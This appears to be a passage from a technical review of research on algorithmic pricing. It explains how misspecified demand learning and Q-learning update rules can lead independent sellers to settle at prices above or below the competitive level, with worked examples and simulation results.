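Light and Wang's sellers face no such response. They have no beliefs about their rivals and might not even know who all of them are. Each seller's estimated slope is wrong, which makes it behave as if it had a conjecture, and an outsider could measure the implied conjecture from the price tests.

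### Light and Wang's algorithm and theorem

Each seller keeps a focal price for a batch of many periods, during which it makes small random changes around that price. It might switch between the focal price and a slightly higher one, as in an A/B test, or among a lower, a middle and a higher price. Two sellers' tests may be correlated, for example because both use the same repricing software.

At the end of the batch, the seller fits a line to the sales and prices from that batch only. If it can see some of its rivals' prices, it includes them in the regression. It then calculates the price that would maximise revenue according to the fitted line, holding the observed rivals' prices at their batch averages. It moves its focal price part or all of the way to the calculated price, within fixed upper and lower limits, and begins a new batch. Each new batch is longer than the last and uses smaller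 tests.

Light and Wang prove that under certain conditions the focal prices converge to a conjectural-variations equilibrium. A seller's conjecture about a rival whose price it observes is zero. Its conjecture about an unobserved rival is the amount by which that rival's tests move with the seller's own, after allowing for the rivals' prices the seller does observe. If the seller observes no rivals' prices, this conjecture is A. With A/B tests, A is the share of periods in which the rival charges its test price when the seller does, minus the share in which the rival does so when the seller does not. If these shares are 75 percent and 25 percent, A is 0.5.

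Two sellers can have different conjectures about each other because each one's A depends on how much its own price varies. Suppose that in the example market one seller tests a higher price in 10 percent of periods and its rival does in half. The rival tests in 95 percent of the periods when the first seller tests and in 45 percent of the others. The first seller's A is then 0.5, but the rival's is only 0.18. The equilibrium formula gives a price of 0.505 and a profit of 0.153 for the first seller, and a price of 0.463 and a profit of 0.170 for the rival. The first seller, which tests less often, makes the larger mistake and earns less, although both earn more than the competitive 0.144.

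The result also holds for models much more flexible than a straight line. Even with unlimited data, a seller can only learn its average sales at the prices it observes, and that average reflects what rivals the seller doesn't observe tended to charge at those times. Light and Wang show that if the seller uses this average to calculate the effect of a small price change, the answer contains the same conjecture term. They allow random demand shocks to hit all sellers at once, but these add no distortion because the sellers choose their price tests independently of the shocks.

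### Conditions and speed

The theorem requires the pattern of correlation between the tests to settle down as batches grow, and the estimated slope to stay negative. It also requires stability, which means that the recommended price must not move too sharply when current prices change. With linear demand and conjectures of zero or more, the stability condition for each seller i is

Σ (1 + 3Aᵢⱼ) bᵢⱼ < 2bᵢᵢ,

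where the sum runs over its rivals j, bᵢᵢ is the sales it loses per unit of its own price, and bᵢⱼ is the sales it gains per unit of rival j's price. So the effect of a seller's own price on its sales must be strong enough relative to the combined effect of its rivals' prices, and the larger the conjectures, the stricter this requirement becomes.

In the example market, the condition is 0.6(1 + 3A) < 1.8, or A < 2/3, so the theorem covers resting prices up to 0.6. The joint-monopoly price of 0.8 is a resting point at A = 1, which is outside this range, so the theorem does not guarantee that sellers reach it. If they start at slightly different prices and move all the way to the recommended price after each batch, the gap doubles each time and the higher-priced seller becomes the lower-priced one. If they move less than two thirds of the way, the gap shrinks, and without noise their prices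 settle at 0.8. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence, but not always necessary.

Light and Wang also examine logit demand, a standard model in which each customer buys from one seller or not at all, with probabilities that depend on the prices. If customers are equally sensitive to every seller's price and the conjectures are zero, prices settle as long as no seller's market share reaches 60 percent at any allowed price. With other conjectures, small market shares still help prices settle. Where the stability condition fails, prices may cycle. Even then, in the long run, each seller moves its price in the direction that would benefit a seller with the same conjectures.

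Under suitable choices of batch length and test size, the average squared distance between the price in period T and its resting point shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The typical distance therefore shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many periods. The rate reflects a compromise on test size, because large tests pick up curvature in demand that a straight line misses, while the effects of small tests are hard to distinguish from noise. The rate matches the best known rate for comparable algorithms that converge to the competitive equilibrium, so a biased estimate does not slow the rate at which sellers approach their resting price. The formula omits a constant that depends on the market, so it can't be used on its own to calculate how many days or years convergence takes.

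The theorem takes the correlation between tests as given. Hansen and colleagues warn that this is only a partial explanation when the algorithms themselves determine the correlation, as UCB does, so they call the regression argument "almost correct intuition". Light and Wang avoid the problem by separating the random tests from the focal price. Their theorem predicts prices for a known pattern of tests, but they leave measuring which patterns occur in real markets to future research.

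### When correlated tests do not raise prices

If every seller records every rival's price and includes it in the regression, all conjectures are zero and prices converge to the competitive level, even if the tests are correlated. In the example, the seller would estimate an effect of −0.9 for its own price and 0.6 for its rival's. Perfectly synchronised tests, which the theorem excludes, are an exception because the two prices always move together and no regression can separate their effects.

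Independent tests lead to the competitive price even if no seller sees any rival's price. This fits the simulations by Hansen and colleagues in which sellers picked their test prices at random and ended at prices close to 0.4.

Seeing only some rivals' prices can push prices below the competitive level. Light and Wang give an example with three small sellers and a large one. The small sellers see the large seller's price but not one another's, and the large seller sees all prices. All the sellers' price tests are positively correlated, at 0.1 between any two small sellers and about 0.45 between each small seller and the large one. Their shared correlation with the large seller would alone produce a correlation of 0.45², or about 0.2, between two small sellers. The actual correlation is only 0.1, so after a small seller accounts for the large seller's price, the other small sellers' prices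 tend to move opposite to its own. Its conjecture about each of them is (0.1 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or −1/8.

A negative conjecture makes a seller think that raising its price loses more customers than it really does. In the two-seller example, the price would be 0.376 if both sellers had a conjecture of −1/8. Giving sellers more information can therefore push prices below the competitive level rather than steadily towards it. If none of the four sellers in the other example saw a rival's price, all their conjectures would be positive and prices would normally be above the competitive level. In the example itself, the small sellers see the large one's price and the large one sees all of theirs, and prices are below the competitive level. Prices would return to that level if the small sellers could also see one another's prices.

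Even without any such information, the timing of the tests can make A negative. Suppose two sellers each test a higher price in a fifth of all periods, but never at the same time. The rival then tests in none of the periods when the seller is testing and in 25 percent of the others, so A is −0.25 and the resting price in the example market is 0.356. Tests that go up and down equally often avoid this problem, because the rival's average price then equals its focal price whether or not the seller is testing. *Competitive Demand Learning* (Yang, Lee and Chen, 2020) presents an algorithm that deliberately coordinates price tests among firms that cannot collude. The firms follow a common schedule, which, according to Light and Wang, leads them to the competitive equilibrium.

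### Does a seller gain by ignoring its rival?

A seller might choose not to record its rival's price if the resulting bias raised its profit. *Should Demand Models Incorporate Competitor Prices?* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) contrasts standard learning theory, under which sellers should include competitors' prices, with research on algorithmic collusion, which suggests that sellers may earn more by deliberately leaving them out.

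Light and Wang show that a seller can earn more either with or without seeing its rival's price. In their example, each seller's demand is 100 minus 10 times its own price plus b times its rival's price. Seller 2 sees seller 1's price, so only seller 1 can have a biased estimate. When b is 9 and seller 1's A is 0.4, seller 1 earns about 882 per period if it does not see its rival's price and 826 if it does. Seller 2 gains even more from seller 1's biased estimate, earning about 1,057 instead of 826. When b is 4 and A is 0.5, seller 1 earns slightly more if it sees its rival's price, 390.6 instead of 389.4.

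Seller 1 earns most when A equals b/20, which is also how much seller 2 raises its own price in the long run for each unit that seller 1 adds. The bias helps seller 1 to the extent that it matches this real response. When b is 9, the ideal A is 0.45, so an A of 0.4 is close. When b is 4, the ideal A is 0.2, and an A of 0.5 leads seller 1 to charge too much. A seller would need to know b and the pattern of its rival's tests to decide whether to ignore its rival's prices, but it knows neither. Sellers are therefore less likely to omit rivals' prices as a deliberate strategy, although they may still do so for convenience.

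### Unequal speed and imitation

Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) also study firms whose demand model ignores competitors, and derive a condition under which prices converge to the competitive level. The abstract, printed in Singapore Management University's *Operations Management Summer Camp 2026* programme (2026), lists three ways prices can end up higher. One is correlated exploration, as in Light and Wang's model, or market-wide shocks. Another is instability, which arises when firms' demands depend strongly on each other's prices or when firms test too little. Learning then drives firms towards outcomes in which they wrongly believe that customers barely respond to price.

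A firm with an advantage in information and timing can deliberately mislead its rival. Suppose that in the example market, a fast seller sees its slow rival's price and copies each of the rival's small tests within the same period, while keeping its own average price at the best reply. The slow seller's A is then 1, so it estimates a slope of −0.3. It ends up charging 0.64 while the fast seller charges 0.48. The fast seller earns 0.207, more than its share of the joint-monopoly profit, and the slow one earns 0.123, less than under competition. Both prices are above the competitive level because one seller has exploited the other's mistake, not because both made the same mistake independently.

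*Driven to Collusion* (Yang, Gao and Wang, 2026), by a different group from the designers of the coordinated schedule, studies imitation. According to Baek and colleagues, its sellers fit the same kind of misspecified line and keep making independent random price changes. These changes alone lead to the competitive price, and prices rise above it only when the sellers also imitate each other's prices. When a seller moves its price towards its rival's, its own prices come to reflect some of the rival's past tests, so the two price histories can become correlated even though the tests were independent. Unlike the sellers that Light and Wang study under the most limited feedback, an imitator must be able to see its rival's price. It could use that price to correct its regression, but it only imitates it.

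Both papers assume linear demand and identical sellers, whereas Light and Wang's theorem also covers other demand curves and sellers that see different sets of rivals. In all three, independent testing does not raise prices when firms test enough and nothing else links their prices. Baek and colleagues disagree that an outside link is needed. In their model, firms stop testing after an initial period, and the repeated price updates then create the correlation.

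Imitation does not always raise prices straight away. *From Imitation to Collusion* reports a laboratory experiment in which people chose how much to produce for 1,200 periods. They did not know how profits depended on output, but after each period they saw what everyone had produced and earned. Within 50 periods, output had risen to highly competitive levels, as theories of imitation predict. After about 100 periods it began to fall, eventually reaching collusive levels. The participants were people who could see each other's profits, so the experiment does not test the mechanism in *Driven to Collusion*, but it shows that imitators' early behaviour can be a poor guide to their later behaviour.

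## Do high prices survive when sellers experiment independently?

In Light and Wang's model, sellers whose price tests are independent end up at the competitive price, but they never stop testing. Other firms may test for a while and then charge the price their software recommends. After that, the recommended prices are the only new data, and separate sellers' recommendations can move together even if their tests did not.

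### Many possible resting prices

Researchers in revenue management, the study of how firms such as airlines set prices, had suggested that a demand model without competitors might still capture the effects of competition, because the sales data come from a competitive market. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examined this idea for two sellers. Each seller estimates demand from its own past prices and sales, as if it were a monopolist, and charges the price that looks best.

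If the sellers know the slope or the intercept of their demand line, prices settle at one predictable level. If they have to estimate both, prices can settle at many different levels, depending on the first few periods.

In the example market, three periods of data are enough to settle the price permanently. Suppose demand has no noise, one seller charges 0.633, 0.433 and 0.533, and its rival charges 0.633, 0.533 and 0.433. The first seller sells 0.29, 0.41 and 0.26 units, and the line that best fits these sales is 0.64 − 0.6p. According to this line, the best price is 0.533, at which the seller would sell 0.32 units. The rival's data give the same line. Both charge 0.533 in period 4 and sell 0.32 units, so the new observation lies on the line and does not change it. Both sellers then charge 0.533 forever, a third more than the competitive price.

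Different price histories lead to different resting prices. If the first seller charges 0.42, 0.22 and 0.32 while its rival charges 0.32, 0.42 and 0.22, both stay at 0.32, which is below the competitive price. Under the earlier formula, the resting price can be anywhere from 0.267, when the sellers' tests always move in exactly opposite directions, to 0.8, when they always match. Cooper and colleagues show that at some of these prices both sellers earn more than they would under competition.

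This result shows which prices can last, but not which are likely. As Baek and colleagues point out, the proof starts from a target price and constructs a history that holds prices there. Prices can rest above the competitive level only if the sellers' tests were positively correlated from the start. In the first history above, for example, both sellers charged 0.633 in the same period. When tests are uncorrelated, prices stay where they are only if the tests were centred on the competitive price. Otherwise they move, and Baek and colleagues studied where they go.

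### How independent tests lead to correlated prices

In the model, each firm first charges random prices around its own average, independently of the other firms. This phase can represent any early price history, including prices a manager set by hand. The firm then stops testing, and in every later period it fits a line to its entire history of prices and sales and charges the best price according to that line.

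Suppose that in the example market, two sellers spend 100 periods switching at random between 0.28 and 0.32. Their average price is 0.3, below the competitive price of 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that demand has no noise and that the two sellers' prices are exactly uncorrelated. Each seller then estimates the correct slope of −0.9 and raises its price to 0.367, the best reply to a rival that charges 0.3.

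Each seller expects to sell 0.33 units at this price but sells 0.37, because its rival has raised its price too. Both sellers' records now contain 100 periods in which both prices were low and one in which both were higher. In these records, the rival's price moves slightly with the seller's own, so A, the previous section's measure of this co-movement, rises from 0 to 0.10. Customers appear less sensitive to price in each seller's next estimate, so the software recommends a further increase. Both sellers follow the recommendation, which raises A again.

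| Period after testing ends | A | Estimated slope | Price both sellers charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.77 | 0.403 |
| 5 | 0.49 | −0.61 | 0.472 |
| 7 | 0.74 | −0.46 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.35 | 0.704 |

Prices pass the competitive level in the third period and eventually settle very close to 0.8. Neither seller sees the other's price, and they experiment independently. They raise their prices at the same time because both started too low.

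The central step in the proof by Baek and colleagues shows that this joint movement does not reverse. Suppose both sellers are charging more than their own past averages, and one seller's recommended price falls back to that seller's average. An observation at the average price does not change the slope of the seller's fitted line. Meanwhile, the rival's average price is still rising, which increases the seller's sales and shifts the line upwards. The recommended price therefore cannot drop below the seller's average. The proof applies in the limit where the testing and pricing phases are both long, so that random noise averages out.

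Prices that start too high also move together. If the test prices average 0.5, the best reply is 0.433, and both sellers cut their prices. A joint cut creates a positive correlation just as a joint increase does, so the sellers again underestimate how sensitive their customers are to price, which pushes the recommended price back up. Once A reaches about 0.4, the recommended price is close to the past average, and the sellers stop cutting a little below 0.5.

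### Which starting prices lead to high prices

The argument works when all sellers begin by moving in the same direction. Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the competitive level if every firm's average test price is above its best reply to the other firms' average, or if every firm's is below it. On a graph of two firms' average test prices, the points that meet each condition form a wedge, which they call a best-response cone, and the two wedges meet at the competitive price.

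In the example market, sellers that average 0.50 and 0.45 are in the upper cone, because their best replies are 0.417 and 0.433, so both would cut their prices. Sellers that average 0.50 and 0.42 are outside it, because the first would cut its price but the second would raise its price to 0.433. The further the test prices are from the competitive price, the more they can differ from each other and still be in a cone. Sellers that start in the upper cone stay above the competitive price, while those that start in the lower cone first have to raise their prices past it.

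With two firms, the cones cover at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average test prices, whatever the demand parameters. Numerical calculations also show high prices from many starting points outside the cones, so a quarter is a conservative figure. When two firms start outside the cones, their final prices are still inside one or on its edge. If they later run a new round of tests around those prices, they end above the competitive level, except in borderline cases such as starting exactly at the competitive price.

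With more firms, the result depends on how similar their test prices are. If each firm picks its average independently from the whole range, the chance that they all fall in a cone shrinks exponentially with the number of firms. Baek and colleagues think firms are more likely to test near the going market price. They model this by letting two firms' averages set a price band and drawing the other firms' averages from within it. When a rival's price has half the effect of a firm's own, the chance of starting in a cone is then at least 37.5 percent with two firms and 42 percent with ten.

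If all firms have the same average test price and vary it equally, the final price has a simple form in the limit of very small tests and a very long pricing phase:

- If the tests are centred below the competitive price, prices rise to the joint-monopoly price.
- If they are centred between the competitive and the joint-monopoly price, prices stay where they are.
- If they are centred above the joint-monopoly price, prices fall to it.

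Sellers that start slightly too cheap therefore end up charging far more than sellers that start slightly too dear. Sellers that start below the competitive price have to raise their prices a long way together before any resting price is within reach, and by then A is close to 1. Sellers that start just above it need only a small joint cut to create enough correlation to hold them there. (The theorem also caps prices so that expected sales can never be negative. In the example market the cap is at most 0.533, and prices that start at 0.3 would stop there.)

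Near the boundary, chance affects where prices end up. In a simulated market with a competitive price of 0.667 and a joint-monopoly price of 1, Baek and colleagues centred both firms' test prices on 0.66. About a quarter of 2,500 runs ended near the competitive price and the rest near the joint-monopoly price. They also calculated outcomes for ten firms whose test prices lay in a common band. The average final price was above the competitive level for 79 percent of the bands, and the mean over all bands was 0.758. The lowest average for any band was 0.652, only slightly below the competitive price.

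Larger price experiments led to lower prices. They add variation to each firm's price that is unrelated to its rivals' prices, which weakens the correlation created when the firms' prices move together.

### Simulated rents in Boston

Baek and colleagues also simulated the market for rented flats in central Boston, where products differ and demand is nonlinear. They combined census data with a demand model that Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim had estimated for the US rental market. The simulated market had 801 representative flats, each priced by a separate firm, and 920 representative households. Baek and colleagues set each flat's cost so that its observed rent was the competitive price. A single owner of all 801 flats would charge roughly 25 percent more than the competitive price for a typical flat.

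Each firm tested rents for 50 periods. For the next 450 periods, it fitted a demand curve that ignored all other rents and charged the recommended rent. The average test rent ranged from 20 percent below the competitive level to 30 percent above it. Each firm's test rents had a standard deviation of 2 or 10 percent, as did the differences between firms' average test rents.

In all four combinations, the median final rent was above the competitive level for most starting points. The tenth-percentile rent was too, except when the tests were centred near the competitive level, where final rents were lowest. Final rents rose as the starting point moved away from that level in either direction. When the firms' test rents were close together, final rents moved towards the joint-monopoly level, as the theorem for identical firms suggests. Rents were closer to competitive when the firms' starting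 points differed more. Larger tests also brought rents closer to competitive, mainly when testing began above the competitive level.

Rents rose quickly. In shorter simulations that began 20 percent above or below the competitive level, even the tenth percentile of rents was above that level after five pricing periods, and most of the increase came within 50. The time this takes depends on how often rents change. If a period is a month, 50 periods of testing and 50 of pricing take more than eight years, but the firms that tested for only ten periods would have higher rents after 15 months.

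In these simulations, the mechanism also works with hundreds of different products and curved demand, as long as every firm ignores the others' rents and stops testing. The results do not show that actual rents in Boston are too high, because the researchers assumed that observed rents were competitive.

### Tests that fade and tests that continue

Wu and Zeevi study sellers that keep testing prices. They call a seller oblivious if its demand model leaves out rivals' prices and informed if the model includes them. In every period, each seller adds a random amount to the price its software recommends, and the result depends on how quickly these amounts shrink.

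In theory, a lone seller should shrink its price tests over time so that the sum of their squares grows with the square root of the number of periods. This balances the value of information against the cost of charging the wrong price. Wu and Zeevi gave two oblivious sellers such a schedule in a market with a competitive price of 1.56 and a joint-monopoly price of 2.08. The typical test shrank from about 0.13 initially to 0.016 after 10,000 periods. In three sample runs with the same demand and schedule, prices ended near the competitive level in one, near the joint-monopoly level in another, and matched neither in the third.

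Wu and Zeevi prove that under fading tests of this kind, each seller's average price settles at a level that depends on chance. The settled prices must satisfy two equations, one for each seller's best price according to its own line. The equations contain four unknowns, the two prices and the two sellers' values of A. Market conditions don't determine A, which depends on how the two prices happened to move before settling. These are the same equations as those of Cooper and colleagues, so many resting prices remain possible even with noisy demand and fading tests. If the tests fade much faster still, random swings in a seller's own demand also leave a permanent error in its estimates.

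When both sellers' tests faded on the same schedule, most simulated runs settled above the competitive price. When one seller's tests faded much more slowly than the other's, prices clustered around the competitive level and no run came near the joint-monopoly price.

This difference arises partly because A, by definition, cannot exceed the ratio of the rival's price spread to the seller's own. If a seller's price varies ten times as much as its rival's, its A is at most 0.1. That seller therefore estimates its slope almost correctly and charges close to its best reply. The rival's A has no such low limit, and its biased estimate usually keeps reducing its profit.

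Wu and Zeevi conclude that near-monopoly prices among oblivious sellers are fragile. These prices require the sellers to have similar testing schedules, which Wu and Zeevi consider unlikely without explicit coordination. They may underrate the chance of accidental similarity, since two sellers that leave the same software on its default settings would have the same schedule without any agreement.

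The seller that tests more has the advantage, so each seller has a reason to test more than its rival. Wu and Zeevi expect this competition to continue until the tests stop shrinking. They prove that prices converge to the competitive level when the tests are independent and constant in size. The proof requires the tests to be large relative to the effect of rivals' prices on sales, but this condition seems much stricter than necessary, because prices still approached the competitive level in simulations of 18 settings that violated it by a factor of ten or more.

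A seller that never stops testing prices loses some profit every period. In the example market, switching between 0.05 above and 0.05 below its best price costs the seller 0.9 × 0.05², or 0.00225, per period, which is 1.6 percent of the competitive profit of 0.144.

The escalation is a prediction about incentives. Wu and Zeevi prove where prices go under each testing schedule, but do not model how sellers would choose a schedule or find out that a rival tests more.

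### Does it pay to model the rival?

An informed seller's slope estimate has no omitted-variable bias, so the seller can taper off its price tests and avoid the cost of constant testing. To set a price, it must also forecast its rival's next price. Wu and Zeevi use the rival's average price so far as that forecast.

The possible pairings can be treated as a game in which each seller chooses whether to model its rival. The table shows how each seller's long-run revenue compares with the competitive level. The figures in brackets are averages from simulations of 60,000 periods. In the simulated market, competitive revenue is 3.19 per seller and joint-monopoly revenue is 3.91.

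| Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 1's revenue | Seller 2's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rival | Ignores rival | Below competitive (2.99 to 3.16) | Below competitive (2.99 to 3.16) |
| Ignores rival | Models rival | Below competitive (3.09) | Competitive (3.19) |
| Models rival | Ignores rival | Competitive (3.19) | Below competitive (3.09) |
| Models rival | Models rival | Competitive (3.19) | Competitive (3.19) |

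A seller earns more by modelling its rival's price, whatever the rival does. In the only equilibrium, both sellers do this and charge the competitive price. Wu and Zeevi advise firms to include competitors' prices in their demand models and not to expect higher profits from ignoring them.

The advantage of tracking a rival's prices can be small. When both sellers ignored each other's prices, revenue was 2.99 with large price experiments but 3.16 with smaller ones, only 1 percent below the competitive level. A firm that has to pay for data on its rivals' prices might reasonably do without it.

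The table also assumes that oblivious sellers never stop testing. If both let their tests fade on the same schedule, Wu and Zeevi's own simulations suggest that they will usually settle between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices, where similar sellers earn more than under competition. The argument against ignoring rivals therefore depends on the prediction that testing will escalate.

Prices can also end up above the competitive level when a seller models its rival. In one variant, the informed seller could predict its oblivious rival's next price exactly, including the random test. It earned 3.41 and its rival 3.14. According to Wu and Zeevi's formula for this case, the informed seller ends up charging 1.84 and the oblivious one 1.98, compared with a competitive price of 1.79. They treat this as an upper limit on what a seller can earn from better forecasts, because a seller cannot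 normally see a rival's random test in advance.

### What separates the two results

The theorems of Baek and colleagues and of Wu and Zeevi are consistent, because firms stop testing prices in the first paper, while constant testing brings prices down to the competitive level in the second. Wu and Zeevi describe the other paper as complementing their analysis of markets where testing dies out. They regard high prices among oblivious sellers as a failure to learn.

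The size of the tests matters as well as their duration. When two identical sellers move their prices together, the movement adds equally to each seller's own price variation and to the variation they share, whereas an independent test adds only to the seller's own. In the worked example, 100 periods of tests at 0.28 and 0.32 add 0.04 in squared deviations from the average price, while the joint climb to 0.8 eventually adds about 25. To add as much independent variation after the climb, the sellers would need around 60,000 periods of tests of the same size, or about 600 periods of tests ten times as large.

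Most of the price tests in Wu and Zeevi's simulations of convergence were large, with a standard deviation between 0.22 and 0.45 in markets with prices of around 1.5, or roughly 15 to 30 percent of the price. In the Boston simulations, the standard deviation was 2 or 10 percent, and the tests stopped after 50 periods. A firm that keeps making small tests may eventually reach the competitive price, but customers could pay more than that for a long time before it does.

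The papers also differ in whether a seller can change its model. The firms that Baek and colleagues study never do, and once prices have settled, they have no reason to, because their sales match their predictions. Yet the missing information, the rival's prices, can be easy to use. In the three-period history that fixed prices at 0.533, a seller that looked up its rival's three prices could calculate its true demand curve exactly and would then find that undercutting is profitable.

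## Why does it matter whether Q-learning updates only the price it charged?

A seller that fits a demand line revises its forecast for every price when new sales come in. A Q-learning program instead keeps a separate value for each price, and the usual version revises only the value of the price it just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, show that this detail can determine whether two sellers end up near the monopoly price or at the competitive one.

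### The two update rules

Let W(p) be a program's value for price p, meaning its current estimate of the profit at that price. The program charges the price with the highest value. Suppose it charges p, its rival charges q, and it earns π(p, q). Asynchronous updating then sets

new W(p) = α × π(p, q) + (1 − α) × old W(p)

and leaves the values of all other prices alone. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, the latest profit counts for a tenth of the new value and the old value for nine tenths.

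Synchronous updating revises the value of every available price p′:

new W(p′) = α × π(p′, q) + (1 − α) × old W(p′).

Here π(p′, q) is the profit that p′ would have earned against the price the rival actually charged. If the program also takes later profits into account, both rules add δ times the highest value in the situation that follows to this period's profit.

"Asynchronous" here describes which values change, whereas *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses the word for when sellers change their prices.

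In the example market with two prices, suppose both sellers once charged 0.4 together for long enough to learn that it earns 0.144. Both now charge 0.8 and have learned that it earns 0.192. Under asynchronous updating, each further period at 0.8 confirms the 0.192 estimate and leaves the 0.144 estimate unchanged. The 0.144 estimate was correct when the rival also charged 0.4, but charging 0.4 against a rival at 0.8 would earn 0.24. Neither seller learns this, so both stay at 0.8.

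In the first period when both sellers charge 0.8, a synchronous learner credits the low price, 0.4, with 0.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the low price rises from 0.144 to 0.154. After seven periods it reaches 0.194 and overtakes the value of the high price, so both sellers switch to 0.4. The high price would now earn nothing, so its value falls towards zero. The value of the low price settles at 0.144, and the sellers stay at 0.4, the competitive price.

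An occasional random test may not be enough to move an asynchronous seller off a high price. A seller that tests 0.4 once earns 0.24, but this raises its value for the low price only to 0.154, still well below 0.192. If the rival keeps charging 0.8, raising that value above 0.192 takes seven such tests, or one test with a learning rate above one half.

### Simulations with identical products

Asker and colleagues summarise their main simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022). Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to supply. Customers buy one unit per period from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 10, and sellers with equal prices split the sale. The monopoly price is therefore 10. Each seller's pricing program chooses among 100 evenly spaced prices from 0.01 to 10, and the competitive price on this grid is 2.03 or 2.13. The programs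 have no memory of past prices and give no weight to future profit, which rules out threats.

The learning rate is 0.1, and each program starts with a random value between 10 and 20 for every price. No price can earn more than 8, so whenever a program tries a price, that price's value drops and the program moves on to another. The inflated starting values make the programs explore without random tests. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

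| Update rule | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Synchronous, knowing only that demand slopes down | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |
| Synchronous, with exact profits for every price | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

With exact profits, all runs settled within about 105 periods. The asynchronous runs took up to 4,600.

Asynchronous sellers settle on a price when they happen to charge it at the same time and each earns at least as much from half the market as its value for any other price. Charging that price again gives them no reason to switch. High prices tend to meet this condition first, because values start high and fall, and splitting the market at a high price earns more than splitting it at a low one. In one run, the sellers matched prices 22 times before settling at 8.89 in period 1,645, where each earned about 3.4 per period. A seller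 that undercut by one step would have earned about 6.8, but its value for that lower price had fallen in earlier periods when it charged that price and didn't get the whole market.

Asker and colleagues prove that if programs ignore future profit, synchronous updating with exact profits can settle only at a competitive equilibrium. Asynchronous updating can settle at any price on the grid with positive probability, as long as the starting values vary enough. Neither result depends on the shape of demand. The synchronous result is consistent with the theorem of Bichler and colleagues, whose mean-based sellers also evaluate each price by the profit it would have earned.

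The resting points of asynchronous programs are experience-based equilibria, a concept that Fershtman and Pakes introduced in 2012. Each program's value for the price it keeps charging must be correct, but its values for other prices may be wrong as long as none is higher than that value.

### More sellers and more tests

In this market, adding a few competitors brings prices down. In 1,000 runs for each number of sellers, asynchronous sellers ended above the competitive price in every run with two sellers, 71.5 percent of runs with three, 19.9 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. But undercutting is unusually powerful here because the products are identical, so the cheapest seller takes the whole market. When Asker and colleagues used logit demand, in which each seller keeps some of its customers, 71.9 percent of runs with four sellers and 60.6 percent with six still ended above the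 competitive price.

Random tests had a weaker effect. The researchers let two asynchronous sellers test prices at random for 10,000 periods, with declining frequency, then stopped the tests. The median final price was 6.27 when the sellers were still testing in 10 percent of periods at the end, and 4.15, still about twice the competitive price, when they were testing in 40 percent. A single test moves a value only a tenth of the way to the new profit, and with so much testing, many of the recorded profits come from periods when the rival was also choosing at random. When the tests stop, the rival's behaviour changes but most of the values do not. Hansen and colleagues simulated epsilon-greedy sellers that kept testing throughout, and their prices ended close to the competitive level.

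### What a seller has to know

Asynchronous updating requires only the seller's own price and profit. A seller that wants to calculate exact profits for the other prices must also know its costs, its rival's price and how its sales depend on both prices. An online shop can often look up rivals' prices, but it has to estimate demand. Asker and colleagues accept that exact calculations may be impossible in many markets. They also doubt that a real seller would ignore everything except the profit at its current price, since even a simple shopkeeper uses today's sales to judge how much would have sold at another price. They therefore expect real programs to lie between these two extremes, depending on the firm's data and how much it invests in the software.

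Some newer programs replace the table of values with a formula. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) places actor-critic algorithms, which learn a pricing rule and a value formula together, closer to synchronous updating. Changing one parameter in the formula changes the estimates for every price, but the estimates for prices the program didn't charge don't necessarily move towards the profits those prices would have earned.

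Synchronous updating also fails if the seller calculates the missing profits from a wrong demand model. Suppose a seller in the example market charges 0.8 and has fitted the demand line 0.48 − 0.3p because its rival's price has always moved with its own. The line predicts that at a price of 0.4 it would sell 0.36 units and earn 0.144, but it would actually sell 0.6 units and earn 0.24. If the seller updates every price using this line, it will stay at 0.8, just as an asynchronous seller does.

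In the version in the middle row of the table, a seller needs much less information. Besides its price and profit, it needs to know only its costs and the quantity it sold. It assumes that it would have sold no more at a higher price and no less at a lower one. It therefore reduces any value for a higher price that would require more sales than it made, and raises any value for a lower price that is too small even for the quantity it sold.

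This rule brings prices down mainly by correcting the inflated starting values. When a seller sells nothing at 5, for example, the rule lowers its values for 5, 6 and 9 together, because it would have sold nothing at the higher prices either. The rule cannot show that undercutting is profitable, because it credits a lower price only with the quantity already sold. In the two-price example, a seller at 0.8 sells 0.24 units, so the rule infers that 0.4 would earn at least 0.096. The seller's old value for 0.4 is 0.144, which is already above that minimum, so the value doesn't change and the seller stays at the high price. The good results in the table may therefore depend on how the programs explore at the start.

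A firm may also have little reason to install a better program. When two sellers offer identical products, prices fall to 2.13 if even one of them updates synchronously with exact profits. Asker and colleagues point out that a seller therefore never does worse by choosing the asynchronous program, whatever its rival uses, and does much better if the rival uses it too. With logit demand, the asynchronous program is always the better choice.

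### When programs value future profit

Synchronous updating no longer guarantees competitive prices once programs take future profits into account. Asker and colleagues gave their programs a memory of both sellers' last prices and a δ of 0.95. On a coarser grid of 25 prices, where the competitive price was at most 2.51, the median final price was 10 with asynchronous updating and 6.25 with synchronous updating. Adding a third seller reduced these medians to 9.17 and 3.34. Two sellers programmed only with the fact that demand slopes down ended at a median of 7.50.

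A synchronous program can calculate what a price cut would have earned this period, but not what would have followed. Its value for a cut therefore includes an estimate of future profits in a situation that never occurs once prices have settled. If that estimate is too low, the program avoids the cut. If the rival also assigns its highest value to a low price in that situation, it would respond to a forced cut by charging a low price, which would look like punishment.

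To separate the effects, the researchers also gave asynchronous programs a memory but set δ to zero. These programs reached an average final price of 8.73, compared with 8.33 for programs with neither memory nor concern for the future and 9.83 for programs with both. So in this market, most of the increase above the competitive price would remain if the programs could not learn to punish.

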